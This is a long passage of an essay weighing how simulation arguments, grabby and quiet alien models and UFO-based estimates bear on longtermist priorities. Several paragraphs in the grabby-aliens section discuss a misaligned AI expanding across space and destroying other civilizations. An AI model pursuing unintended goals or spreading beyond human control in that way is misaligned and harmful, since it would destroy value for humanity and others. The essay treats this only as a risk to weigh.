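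Thomas offers a way to reach the smaller lead without counting copies. Critics of the usual simulation argument ask how we could know that simulated people outnumber the rest, since if we are in a simulation, we have never seen the world outside it. Thomas therefore asks what we should expect if we are *not* in a simulation, because then what we know about computing and human motives describes the real world. He argues that the odds that we are simulated are at least the ratio of simulated to unsimulated people we should expect on that assumption.

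Suppose that if we are unsimulated, there is a 90% chance that there are no simulated people like us and a 10% chance that there are 100 for each unsimulated one. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people like us is then 10. Give being unsimulated a weight of 9 in a world without simulations and a weight of 1 in a world with them. In a world with simulations, we are 100 times as likely to be simulated as not, so being simulated gets a weight of 100. The odds that we are simulated are therefore 100 to 10, or ten to one, even though we started out thinking that simulations were unlikely.

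If the 50% chance that F is 10^-6 is also our estimate assuming we are unsimulated, the odds that we are simulated become about 5 × 10^23 to one. The far future's lead then falls to 20 million, the same as when we count copies.

In *A Stranger Priority*, a doctoral thesis on topics that could unsettle longtermism, Carlsmith (2022) doesn't think we have to accept Thomas's starting point. If simulated people greatly outnumbered everyone else, we would almost certainly be among them. So if we find that we are unsimulated, we should conclude that simulations are rare. The expected ratio, assuming we are unsimulated, may then be low, in which case the argument no longer gives high odds.

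Carlsmith notes that this reply creates a problem for longtermists. If we are unsimulated, our descendants will almost certainly not create many simulations of people like us, possibly because they never reach such advanced technology. Carlsmith also prefers the self-indication assumption (SIA) to SSA. In the 50:50 case, SIA gives the 20 million figure too, because it assigns more probability to worlds with many observers in our position. But SIA seems to make us certain that the universe is infinite, and in an infinite universe, comparing numbers of observers may no longer make sense. Carlsmith concludes that it isn't clear whether simulation arguments defeat longtermism or only lower the expected value of acting on it.

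### Long, small and unconscious simulations

Some simulations might last long enough to have a far future of their own, so far-future work would matter inside them too. Tomasik gives the example of two simulations, each with a future a fifth as large as the real one. He replies that the formula already covers this. Nearly all the experience in such a simulation comes after space settlement, so long simulations push F towards zero, and anyone making the objection is in effect confident that F is tiny. He expects many short simulations and a few long ones, as with computer programs and companies. Carlsmith adds that people in a long simulation might run simulations of their own. We could apply the same argument again and conclude that we are probably in one of the inner ones.

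It is still hard to see why F should be as high as one in a million. If simulators divided their attention among periods of history in proportion to how much experience each contained, the few centuries before space settlement would get about E/N, or 10^-30, of the total. Tomasik replies that at least a few civilizations would probably value ancestor simulations for their own sake, and guesses that this keeps F above 10^-15 or 10^-20. At those values, the far future would still outweigh the near term by a factor of 10^16 or 10^21.

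In a LessWrong exchange titled *Are we so good to simulate*, one side points out that astronomically many things would take few resources to do, but resources are finite, so only a few of those things will happen. The other replies that there is only one real version of us, so a few simulations are enough to make us unsure which we are. That is true, but ten simulated Earths for every real one would only divide the far future's advantage over the near term by 11, so simulations have to be astronomically common to matter for priorities.

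Simulators might also save money by including only a few real minds. Hanson imagines a simulated party that lasts one night, in which people outside the building come into existence only if the guest of honour goes for a walk. Schwitzgebel thinks that if we are in a simulation, we should give substantial credence, perhaps 10%, 50% or 90%, to the simulation being so small or brief that many of our ordinary beliefs are false. Chalmers points out that large simulations hold more people. If there are a million simulations of one person and one simulation of a billion people, a random inhabitant is a thousand times as likely to be in the large one. Schwitzgebel accepts this reasoning but doubts that anyone would pay for so many large simulations, since today we rarely simulate worlds with billions of individually modelled people.

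Small simulations weaken the case for near-term work less than this suggests. In a world that contains only one room, no charity helps anyone, so near-term and far-future work are equally useless there and the ratio between their values stays the same. The ratio changes only if small simulations take resources away from full ones. If they took nine-tenths of those resources, F would fall to a tenth of its value and the far future's lead would rise from a factor of 10 million to 100 million.

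Farmed animals could be at particular risk of being left out of simulations. Tomasik suggests there might be 5 or 20 times as many simulations without animals as with them. He thinks most accurate simulations would include farm animals, at least while someone was watching. Simulations that use little computing power might also leave out distant people in poverty, so this doesn't clearly favour giving out bednets over helping hens.

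Simulated people may not be conscious. If they aren't, we know that we aren't simulated people, because we are conscious. In the expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the median probability that conscious computer systems are possible in principle was 90%. Summers and Arvan (2021) argue in *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments* that if panpsychism (the view that consciousness is a basic feature of matter) or a related view called panqualityism is true, the only way to live in a simulation may be as a brain in a vat. That would presumably take far more resources than running software.

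Tomasik replies that anyone who dismisses simulated minds should also care less about the far future, where most minds would probably be digital. But on Bostrom's biological estimate, the future would still be enormous, and there would be no conscious simulations to reduce our chance of influencing it. Even a 10% chance that minds must be biological could restore a huge lead for the far future for someone who reasons as a single copy under SSA, though it barely changes the result for someone who counts copies.

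### Influence on the simulators

If we are in a simulation, we might still affect the world outside it. Carlsmith thinks this question would then matter more, since what we do could change our simulators' later choices. Tomasik doubts that it gives us much to aim for. Simulators who wanted to learn about the universe would do better to ask an advanced AI than to create a planet of primates. If they wanted to see how civilizations develop, they would learn that whatever we did. Our world would also be one result among many, like a single reply to a survey of 5,000 people. And the simulators might have values we would not want to serve.

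More troublingly, if we reduce the number of wild animals to prevent their suffering, our world may take less computing to simulate, and the simulators could use the savings to run more worlds like it. In the worst case, a 10% cut in wildlife would lead to 10% more simulated Earths and so prevent almost no suffering. The problem is smaller if most of the computing goes to weather, soil and oceans. If those took 99% of it, halving plant growth would save only about 0.5%.

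More humane slaughter doesn't raise this worry, because it removes suffering without noticeably reducing the computation needed to simulate the world. So if we are probably simulated, we have some reason to prefer reforms that improve animals' lives or deaths over those that reduce their numbers.

### Can anyone simulate a world like ours?

In 2025 the astrophysicist Franco Vazza argued that astrophysical limits make it "(nearly) impossible" that we live in a simulation. Cannon (2025) disputes this in *Vazza Overstates Constraints on the Simulation*. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* explains that Vazza's limits apply to a computer that obeys our physics and simulates the whole universe in the finest detail, which Bostrom never proposed.

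*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) goes further and argues that the simulation hypothesis is logically impossible, because a complete description of the universe includes truths that no algorithm can derive, so no computer could reproduce it. But an ancestor simulation only has to give its inhabitants consistent experiences, not reproduce the whole universe, and it could treat distant galaxies as points of light. The argument would threaten Tomasik's calculation if human thought itself depended on something no computer could carry out. He considers a similar possibility, that brains rely on quantum effects that require too much computation to simulate, and replies that this would settle the matter only if we were nearly certain of it.

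The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2026) argues instead from the quality of our experience. Most programs that produced simulated experience would make it much poorer and more chaotic than ours. We can't assume that simulators would want coherent worlds, because we have no prior knowledge of their aims, or even that anyone created the simulations on purpose. This also casts doubt on any estimate of F, though Thomas's approach gives a partial answer, since if we are unsimulated we do know something about the people whose descendants might run simulations.

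In *On whether we're living in a simulation*, Aaronson objects that we can't just count the simulations our descendants might run. We would also have to consider that we might already be several levels down in a chain of nested simulations, and he has no idea what probabilities to give the levels.

Thomas describes nested simulations in which a ground-level world runs 100 simulated worlds, each of which runs 100 more. About 99% of these worlds contain no simulations, so if people on Earth began running simulated worlds, it could be evidence that we are *not* in one. Preston Greene argues in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* that creating simulations could end one's own world. Civilizations that take this risk seriously may decide not to create any, which is another reason to doubt that we are in a simulation.

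How much these doubts matter depends on the version of the calculation. If we count copies, being 99% sure that the critics are right raises the far future's lead only from 10 million to a billion. If we reason as a single copy under SSA, even a 1% credence that the critics are right restores the far future's lead to within a factor of 100 of 10^31.

### Present wrongs and future ones

Tomasik compares the far future with the next few decades, and most local s-risks would arise between the two. A short simulation would end before many of these risks arrived. Thomas and Tomasik both cite Peter Jenkins's suggestion that simulators would probably end a simulation once simulation technology became widely available within it, to avoid running simulations within simulations. Jenkins concluded that planning beyond that date would be futile.

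An early end to the simulation would rule out some local s-risks more than others. People could probably create vast numbers of suffering artificial minds only once they had something close to simulation technology, which *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (Saad 2023) counts as a likely source of catastrophic risk. Simulating so many minds would also take a lot of computing power, so simulators trying to save it would have reason to stop before such a catastrophe. A large expansion of factory farming over the next 20 years needs no such technology, so more simulations would last long enough to include it.

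Suppose a present wrong has ten billion victims, while a future local s-risk has a 0.1% chance of producing 10^15 victims in 2150, or 10^12 in expectation. If the same money would remove an equal share of either problem, the future risk is 100 times as important. Now suppose there are a million simulated Earths for each real one. Half of them run for at least 20 more years, but only one in 10,000 reaches 2150. Work against the present wrong then helps on about 500,000 Earths, and work against the future risk helps on about 100, so the present wrong becomes about 50 times as important as the future risk.

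Longer-lasting simulations would change this result. Suppose half still last 20 years from today, but the number running then halves each time the elapsed time doubles, at 40 years, 80 years and so on. About 80,000 would then reach 2150, and the future risk would still be about 16 times as important as the present wrong. Tomasik expects a long-tailed distribution like this one, while a cut-off like the one Jenkins describes would weaken the case for work on future risks much more.

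In both cases, the possibility that we live in a simulation shifts priority from preventing future local s-risks towards addressing moral catastrophes already under way. It doesn't favour addressing those catastrophes over ordinary aid, because bednets also do most of their good within a few decades. A donor choosing between bednets and cage-free campaigns still has to compare how many beings each one helps and how badly they would otherwise suffer.

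## Models of other civilizations taking the resources we would have used

Bostrom's estimate of 10^52 future lives assumes that the space within our descendants' reach will stay empty unless they fill it. If other civilizations are spreading too, our descendants will have to share that space, and others will use much of it even if humanity dies out. Unlike near aliens or simulators, these civilizations would have no control over Earth, because they probably wouldn't reach us for hundreds of millions of years.

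### The grabby aliens model

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby" civilizations, which expand fast, visibly change the space they hold, stop new civilizations from arising there and last until another grabby civilization displaces them. Quiet civilizations stay small, die out early or leave no visible mark.

The model begins with an idea the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983. To produce a civilization, life on a planet may have to pass several "hard steps", such as the origin of life or of complex cells. A step is hard if it would take, on average, far longer than the planet stays habitable. If there are n hard steps, the chance of completing them all within time T is proportional to T^n. A planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth therefore has ten times the chance of producing a civilization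 if there is one hard step, and a million times the chance if there are six. The same mathematics describes cancer, which typically needs six or seven rare mutations in one cell.

We can roughly estimate the number of steps from Earth's history. On the few planets that pass all the steps in time, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, even if some are much harder than others. The time left after the last step is about as long as the gap between steps. Earth's habitable period lasts about 5.4 billion years, of which about 1.1 billion remain, which suggests 4 steps. Life took only about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests 12. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as their middle estimate and treat 3 to 12 as plausible.

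If there are that many hard steps, we seem to have arrived very early. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, but the average star will last over five trillion years, according to the Grabby Aliens website. If planets around long-lived stars can support life, most civilizations should arise there, long after ours. With six hard steps, we would be among the earliest 1% of civilizations if some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years. Even if no planet stayed habitable beyond ten billion years, we would be in about the first 10%.

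Grabby civilizations would explain why we seem to have arisen early. Once they fill the universe, no new civilization can arise in empty space, so any civilization that sees an empty sky must have arisen before then. We are not early compared with other civilizations that arose before then.

The model has three parameters. The number of hard steps comes from Earth's history, and the rate at which grabby civilizations arise comes from treating our own date as a random draw from the dates when they begin. Their speed comes from the fact that we can't see any. If they are common, this suggests that they expand fast, because slower ones would be visible for longer before they reached us. Suppose one starts a billion light years away. If it expands at half the speed of light, its first light takes a billion years to get here and its frontier takes two billion, so observers on Earth could watch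 it grow for a billion years. At 90% of light speed, they could watch it for only about 110 million years.

On these estimates, grabby civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, and we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants become one of these civilizations, they will have far less than the whole reachable universe, but still a great deal, since Bostrom's figure of 10^38 human minds existing at once is for a single supercluster.

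The model also bears on whether we will expand at all. We are currently a quiet civilization. Hanson and colleagues calculate that if even one other quiet civilization has ever existed in our galaxy, fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilizations can go on to become grabby. If astronomers found the ruins of one nearby, we would have to suspect that our own chance of becoming grabby was about that low. This would reduce the value of preventing cosmic s-risks as much as the value of preventing extinction, so it would be a reason to favour local work. Astronomers have found no such ruins so far.

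### Does our early date show that they exist?

Tristan Cook rebuilt the model in 2022 in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. Cook assigned wide uncertainty to eight quantities, including the number and difficulty of the hard steps, how long planets stay habitable, and the share of civilizations that become grabby. He then updated on when in the universe's history we appeared, the age and remaining life of our planet, and the fact that we see no grabby civilizations.

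The answer depends almost entirely on how we reason from our own existence. The table shows how confident we should be that we are alone in the observable universe, for three starting views about how easily life arises.

| Approach | Life arises easily | Middle view | Life is rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| SSA, among civilizations that have not expanded | 64% | 85% | 92% |
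| SSA, among all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |
| Counting copies, total view | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Counting copies, average view | 70% | 89% | 94% |

SIA favours worlds with many civilizations in our position. In these worlds, life is common enough to produce such civilizations, but not so common that grabby civilizations took over before our time. Many grabby civilizations eventually fill the space around us.

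The last two rows show how to act given a moral goal, and are not really probabilities. Cook counts all our exact copies and asks which worlds their decisions affect most, as in the second version of Tomasik's calculation. Someone who wants the largest total welfare should act as if other grabby civilizations almost certainly exist, with around 40 of them in a region the size of the one we can affect. If they want the highest average welfare instead, they should act as if we are probably alone, because our descendants would be a small fraction of everyone in a crowded universe.

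The SSA rows contradict Hanson and colleagues, who also implicitly used SSA. Under SSA, a simpler explanation for our early date is that planets around long-lived stars may be uninhabitable. Most civilizations would then arise around stars like the Sun, at roughly our time, so explaining our date would not require a deadline after which new civilizations can't arise.

Cook also suggests that the original argument changes its comparison group. Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps by treating us as typical of life on planets that last about as long as Earth. They then find us surprisingly early compared with all advanced life, including life on planets that last hundreds of times longer. If we treat ourselves as typical of all advanced life in both parts of the argument, and long-lived planets are habitable, our presence on a short-lived planet is evidence that there are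 few hard steps, in which case we are much less early.

Astronomers could help settle this by finding out whether planets around red dwarfs, the smallest and longest-lived stars, can support advanced life. When Cook assumes that some planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years and spreads the other uncertainties evenly, the SSA probability that we are alone falls to 59%. If we were certain that planets around red dwarfs could support advanced life, the existence of other grabby civilizations would be the more likely conclusion under SSA too.

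Barta (2023), in *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, objects that the sampling rule also leads to a false prediction. If we should expect to be typical observers, and grabby civilizations will fill the universe with observers, then we should expect to belong to one. Excluding their members from the comparison because we know we aren't among them would also justify excluding observers around red dwarfs, since we know we don't live there either. Our arrival would then no longer look early, and there would be nothing to explain. Barta considers the possibility that grabby civilizations contain hardly any observers, perhaps because unconscious machines do the expanding, but finds it unappealing. If true, it would also matter for priorities, since space full of unconscious machines would contain neither happiness nor suffering.

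Another objection compares the inference with the doomsday argument, which is the SSA case against a future of 10^52 lives. Suppose that 1,000 civilizations will ever arise if grabby ones take over, and a million if they don't. We are then 1,000 times as likely to find ourselves among the first 1,000 if grabby civilizations take over. How much this should change our estimate of a takeover depends on how likely one would seem to someone who knew how stars and planets develop but not when they lived, and nobody has ever been in that position. The evidence would raise a starting probability of 1 in 30 to about 97%, but a starting probability of 1 in a million to only about 0.1%.

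A low starting figure is defensible because the hypothesis requires that civilizations can cross the space between galaxies, survive for billions of years, visibly transform what they hold and keep others from arising there. Some might expand without visible change. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the absence of a visible frontier would then be only weak evidence that nobody is expanding.

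Our early date is therefore poor evidence for grabby civilizations. The better case for expecting other civilizations comes from the self-indication assumption (SIA) or from counting copies, and neither depends on the puzzle of why we are early. People who hold the total view and accept the copy-counting version of Tomasik's argument should also take seriously the possibility of a universe with many civilizations.

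### How much would others recover?

Even if other civilizations exist, we need to know what would happen to our share of space without us. A 2025 essay series that includes *The Convergent Path to the Stars* addresses this with the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis, which holds that little value is lost if humanity never spreads into space. The hypothesis combines the claims that other civilizations would use most of the resources we would have used and that they would do about as much good with each unit as we would.

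To estimate how much others would take, the series draws on Cook's model and an older, more cautious one by Lukas Finnveden. The table gives the share of our descendants' potential resources that others would eventually take if our descendants never expanded.

| What you count | Finnveden's model | Cook's model |
|---|---|---|
| Only your own effects | at most 1% | at most 50% |
| The effects of all your exact copies | 64% | 84% |

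The rows differ because a crowded universe contains more civilizations like ours, and so more copies of you. If you count those copies, crowded universes get more weight in your decisions, but if you count only yourself, the chance that the space around us is empty matters most, because our descendants would have the most to gain there.

The 84% is a reading from one of Cook's graphs. Other civilizations would arrive later than our descendants, after many stars had burned out, which might lower the figure to about 79%. On the other hand, if humans died out, another species on Earth might build a civilization within the billion years or so that the planet has left, which would raise the figure. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen doubts that another species would do so in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett 2025). He thinks evolution doesn't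 tend to repeatedly produce technological cultures that build on themselves from one generation to the next.

In Cook's simulated worlds, the share of space that a grabby civilization from Earth would get varies widely. In the world that best fits our observations, about 7,000 grabby civilizations arise in a volume the size of the observable universe, and one from Earth would get around 0.1% of the space that light leaving here could ever reach. In the world where decisions matter most on the total view, only about 150 arise, and one from Earth would get 31% of the space that light could reach, or about half of what it could have reached without competitors.

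### Is humanity typical?

*The Convergent Path to the Stars* bases its estimate of how well others would use the resources on the mediocrity principle, the idea that we should consider ourselves typical until we have evidence otherwise. Because we know very little about how a civilization's origins affect what it does billions of years later, we would need strong evidence that humanity is unusual before expecting its descendants to do much better or worse than others. The series' guess is that other civilizations would produce 95% to 99% as much value per unit of resources as we would. Multiplying a more cautious 90% by the 84% implies that others would recover about 75% of the value.

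How well other civilizations would use these resources is much more speculative than the estimate of the resources themselves. If what is valuable depends partly on human nature, we should expect our descendants' values to be closer to it than those of creatures with a different evolutionary history. If there are moral truths that any intelligent species can discover, aliens may find them too, but even a modest chance that value depends partly on human nature favours a human future. Aliens might also lack consciousness, although humans could instead be unusual in some way that makes them worse.

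Not knowing which civilization would do better is also different from knowing that they would do equally well. A donor might reasonably refuse to put a number on the comparison, and then the argument gives no definite discount for extinction. But for people willing to use a best guess, the mediocrity principle is a sensible starting point.

The series draws three conclusions about priorities. Preventing extinction from nuclear war or pandemics becomes about 75% less important for the far future. Work on advanced AI should focus more on making our expansion go well if it happens than on making it happen. And it may be worth making an AI less likely to spread through space if it turns out to be misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend).

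For example, suppose an expansion from Earth is worth 1 if it goes well and 0 if a misaligned AI carries it out, with even odds of each. The expected value of expanding is then 0.5. If humanity dies out first, other civilizations create 75% as much expected value, or 0.375. Making sure we survive to expand therefore adds only 0.125, compared with 0.5 in an empty universe. Making sure the expansion goes well still adds 0.5. Stopping a misaligned AI from leaving Earth adds 0.375, because other civilizations can then use space that the AI would have wasted.

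### The risk of replacing ourselves with something worse

In a thought experiment from an earlier version of the argument, from 2022, a telescope finds city lights on a planet orbiting the nearest star. Civilizations would then probably be common throughout the galaxy. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone, and held that the difference between the two wars is greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war. According to the 2022 argument, this would no longer be true if neighbours were ready to settle the galaxy in our place, because the larger war would do little harm to the far future.

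The example also suggests that we should take more risks. Suppose a safe course leads to a future worth 50, while a risky technology gives even odds of extinction or a future worth 100. In an empty universe, the two options are equally good. If others would replace us and create a future worth 45, the risky option is worth (100 + 45)/2, or 72.5.

But other civilizations would have to replace almost all of the lives lost to extinction to overturn Parfit's comparison. If our survival would lead to 10^30 happy lives and other civilizations would replace 90% of them, extinction would still mean 10^29 fewer happy lives, far more than the roughly eight billion people alive today. Even the resources of our own solar system could support much more life than Earth does now, and distant civilizations would take hundreds of millions of years to arrive and use them.

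A more important reply is that some catastrophes would not leave our space free for others. In discussions of both versions, critics point out that a misaligned AI could expand across the region our descendants would have held and destroy other civilizations as it went. One critic of the 2025 series asks whether the hypothesis would make letting such an AI loose about as acceptable as letting aliens take over. The series' author answers that an alien civilization also has some chance of guiding its own AI towards good ends, whereas with a misaligned AI that attempt has already failed. So we can't treat such an AI as a typical civilization.

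If the risky technology is AI, this undoes the argument for taking risks. If failure produces a misaligned AI that creates nothing of value and keeps other civilizations out, the gamble in the example is again worth 50. If the AI instead creates vast suffering, the gamble is worth less than the safe course.

### Existing and existing well

If other civilizations would take the resources we would have used, a universe with our descendants can be worth almost the same as one without them, which makes the value of our existing close to zero. The value of existing well, which is the difference between a good and a bad future for those descendants, can still be as large as it would be without other civilizations.

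Suppose other civilizations would recover a share r = 0.9 of our region and do as well with it as we would at our best. Let a good expansion by our descendants be worth +1 and a terrible one −1. The table gives the total value of what happens in that region.

| What our descendants do | Nobody else comes | Others recover 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Never expand | 0 | 0.9 |
| Expand and do well | +1 | +1 |
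| Expand and do terribly | −1 | −1 |

When others are waiting to use the space, a good expansion is only 0.1 better than no expansion, a tenth of what it would add in an empty universe, but the difference between a good and a terrible expansion is 2 in both columns. A terrible expansion is 1.9 worse than no expansion, compared with 1 worse in an empty universe, because it keeps out others who would have done well.

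The same holds for someone who counts only suffering. Suppose a terrible expansion by us would cause 100 units of suffering, a good one would cause none, and a typical civilization would cause 50 if it held our whole region. If we disappear, others take 90% of the region and cause 45 units, which is 55 fewer than our terrible expansion and 45 more than our good one. Changing our future from terrible to good prevents 100 units whatever others would have done. A suffering-focused donor who believes the universe is crowded therefore has less reason to care whether humanity expands, but still has just as much reason to make any expansion go well.

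Will MacAskill makes a related point in Tremlett's symposium. He finds it hard to believe that a very large and happy society that never leaves the solar system would achieve less than a 10^22nd of all possible value merely because about 10^22 stars are within reach. If there is a limit to how good a future can be, filling more space may add little value, even when nobody else wants that space. But this doesn't imply a limit to how bad a future can be, so this view too could make expansion less important without making cosmic s-risks less important.

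Competition lowers the stakes of cosmic s-risks in one way, because our descendants would control less space in which to cause suffering. In the simple model from earlier, this reduces K, the ratio of the cosmic stake to the local one. If rivals left our descendants only 0.1% of the space they could otherwise have had, cosmic work that would have been 500,000 times as good as local work would be only 500 times as good. If cosmic work would have been only 500 times as good without rivals, local work would now be twice as good as cosmic work.

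But we don't know how crowded space is, so someone who maximises expected value has to average over the possibilities, and the emptier universes contribute most of that average. For example, if we are equally likely to keep 0.1% or half of the resources, we keep about 25% on average, so K falls only by a factor of four.

Rivals could also add to the cosmic risks that we can influence. Cook thinks the main practical use of these results may be in designing advanced AI, since its values and commitments might last until it meets other civilizations. Good design could then make conflict less likely. If such conflicts would cause great suffering, money spent on cosmic s-risks could also go toward preventing them. In Cook's best-fitting world, the chance that light from a grabby civilization reaches us in the next century is about one in 20 million, but people may settle the relevant features of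 AI long before any contact.

These civilizations are also too far away to reduce suffering on Earth. They won't end factory farming or stop people from creating artificial minds that suffer, so local work is as valuable as before. It rises in priority only to the extent that cosmic work loses value, and even extinction prevention doesn't lose much. If other civilizations would recover 75% of the value lost through our extinction, the far-future benefit of preventing extinction falls by a factor of four. A donor who thought extinction prevention was 500,000 times as good as local work should now think it is 125,000 times as good. The same reduction could easily lead the donor to move money from preventing extinction to preventing cosmic s-risks, since the two may have been close in value.

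## Estimates of whether a more advanced power already controls our region

Grabby civilizations would take hundreds of millions of years to reach us, so they don't yet affect humanity's control of its own region. But an older civilization might have spread through this part of the universe long ago without leaving visible traces. Vinding treats this as a conjecture and is agnostic about it. We can work out its implications for priorities without believing it, and then ask how much weight it deserves.

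### The quiet expansionist model

A quiet expansionist civilization spreads as widely as a grabby one but makes no changes that others can see from afar. It lets new life arise in the space it controls and intervenes only when a younger civilization comes close to matching its technology. The sky could therefore look empty to us even if such a civilization controlled all the space we can see.

Aliens could have reasons to expand so far and then use so little. Vinding thinks their most likely reason for coming to Earth is to gather information. A civilization that expects to meet others as powerful as itself will want to know what they are like, and it could learn by watching younger civilizations develop. Even if it can simulate such histories, real cases would make the simulations more accurate. Open contact would distort the results, which is also why people who study wild animals try to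 stay unnoticed. Vinding gives a 75% chance that aliens here for this reason would not be clearly visible. They might also want to hide from rivals, or to keep a huge civilization from drifting apart. Or advanced civilizations might have a truce to leave most of space alone, somewhat as states do with international waters.

Critics doubt that everyone would stay quiet, since a single breakaway faction could start using the stars visibly. Vinding answers that the majority could hunt down a small faction. Different civilizations wouldn't need to agree either if the first in a region imposed quiet on all later ones, perhaps across a billion light years. This would be hard for any government, because a message would take a billion years to cross such a region, so local forces would have to enforce the policy for very long periods without central direction.

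Quiet civilizations might also lose most of space to grabby rivals. Capturing most of a star's energy makes a civilization visible, and one that does without this energy might expand more slowly. Vinding replies that expanding at the frontier may take little energy, so light scouts could outpace the builders of giant structures, and that advanced civilizations of either kind might travel at close to the speed of light.

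The model doesn't immediately explain why we appeared so early in the universe's history, which the grabby aliens model was designed to explain. This is a weak objection, because we may not be early if planets around long-lived stars are uninhabitable. Quiet rulers could also impose their own deadline for life to appear, for example by preventing new life once they met a rival and no longer had a reason to hide.

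### Would most civilizations like ours live under quiet rulers?

Suppose in one universe, grabby civilizations take over after 1,000 civilizations like ours have arisen, while in another, quiet civilizations let 100,000 arise. SIA multiplies the odds in favour of the second universe by 100. SSA alone favours neither universe. But in a universe with both kinds of expansion, most civilizations at our stage would be in the quiet regions, so SSA suggests that we are too.

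Simulations complicate this, because grabby civilizations might simulate far more people like us than quiet ones allow to evolve. Vinding thinks it is unclear which kind would run more simulations.

A bigger limitation is that the argument compares quiet expansion only with grabby expansion and with universes where life is rare. If civilizations are common but none can cross interstellar space, just as many reach our stage as under quiet expansion, but nobody rules them. SIA gives no reason to favor a universe with quiet rulers over this one. Our descendants would have little cosmic influence in either, but without rulers, nobody would step in to limit what happens on Earth.

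### A one percent starting point

Vinding starts with a prior of 1%, the probability we should give to aliens being nearby before looking at what happens on and around Earth. This is the product of two rough guesses, a 10% chance that at least one advanced civilization could have reached us by now and a 10% chance that such a civilization would keep a presence here.

In support of the first guess, Vinding cites research suggesting that our galaxy may have 300 million habitable planets, which implies about 20 trillion within 300 million light years. Life might also have spread between star systems early on, in which case life related to ours could exist nearby even if life is rare elsewhere. We see no signs of other civilizations, which is evidence against all this, but light from distant places is old. If expansion typically began 600 million years ago, we would see anything more than 600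 million light years away as it was before then, so only civilizations closer than that could be visible.

Nobody knows how likely a civilization is to arise on a given planet, so the number of planets alone can't show whether a more advanced power already controls our region. If the chance is 1 in 10^20 per planet, there is only about a 1 in 5 million chance that any civilization arises on 20 trillion planets. Vinding accepts that priors a few orders of magnitude below 1% could be defensible.

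For the second guess, Vinding asks how likely humans would be to send probes to other planets with life and maintain them there if they could, and thinks 10% is reasonable. *Essays on UFOs and Related Conjectures* adds that there may be a 1% to 10% chance that our descendants' probes will study civilizations at our present stage. We should then think it even more likely that someone is studying us, because if explorers visit even two such planets, the observed civilizations outnumber the observing ones. But someone who thinks life is extremely rare will expect our probes to find nobody, and so should give both possibilities a low probability.

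### From the prior to an estimate

Vinding next estimates the probability that aliens, if they were here, would leave no trace (10%), be visible occasionally (30%) or be clearly visible (60%). They are not clearly visible, so either we see no trace of them or we occasionally see apparent signs of them. The table shows the probability of each observation with and without near aliens, and the resulting probability that they are here.

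| Evidence | If aliens are here | If they are not | Probability that they are here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing truly unusual | 10% | 98% | 0.1% |
| Occasional sightings of truly unusual craft | 30% | 1.5% | 17% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. For the first row the calculation is

(0.01 × 0.10) / (0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.98) ≈ 0.001,

and for the second it is

(0.01 × 0.30) / (0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.015) ≈ 0.17.

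The 1.5% allows for other explanations of truly unusual craft, such as secret human technology.

The two results differ by a factor of more than 160, so the estimate depends almost entirely on whether any of the sightings are truly unusual. Someone who is unsure can average the two results. The next table shows these averages for Vinding's prior and for a prior 100 times lower.

| Confidence that some sightings are truly unusual | Near aliens, prior of 1% | Near aliens, prior of 0.01% |
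|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.003% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| 100% | 17% | 0.2% |

Vinding leans towards thinking that some sightings are truly unusual, but Vinding's own numbers imply a prior probability of only about 2%. To become 50% confident, we would need evidence more than 50 times as likely if some craft are truly unusual as if none are.

### What investigators have found

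Vinding's main example is the Nimitz incident of 2004, in which US Navy pilots and radar operators reported an object that moved in ways no known aircraft could. Vinding can't see how birds, balloons, helicopters or drones could explain all of their testimony. The sceptic Mick West has offered ordinary explanations for much of the best-known UFO footage, including an infrared video from this incident. Observers often misjudge how far away an object is, and a camera on a moving plane can make a slow object look fast. Vinding finds several of West's explanations convincing, but argues that explaining the Nimitz video would not explain the accounts of pilots who saw the object directly.

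The Pentagon's All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO) investigates reports of unidentified anomalous phenomena, the official term for UFOs. Its *Report on the Historical Record of U.S. Government Involvement* (2024) reviews the government's past involvement with the subject. The review found no evidence of extraterrestrial life, according to Tucker's Associated Press article *Pentagon report* (2024).

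More recent figures come from AARO's *Fiscal Year 2025 Consolidated Annual Report on Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena*, which the Pentagon released in July 2026. The office received 319 new reports and resolved 370 old and new ones, all of which it attributed to ordinary causes such as balloons, birds, satellites, aircraft and drones. It archived 191 of the new reports for lack of data and judged that nine deserved further analysis. It is still investigating a Navy report of about 100 airborne objects off Virginia. Some reports from near sensitive sites described objects that seemed to outperform any known technology, but none of these included technical data.

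The resolved cases are a biased sample, since investigators can only resolve a report that contains enough information. A report with too little data would end up in the archive whether it described an alien craft or a balloon. Older cases favour ordinary explanations, because those resolved with better tools and data have so far turned out to be ordinary objects. For example, a new modelling tool let analysts attribute 238 reports to sunlight reflecting off satellites, and more than half of these were left over from earlier years.

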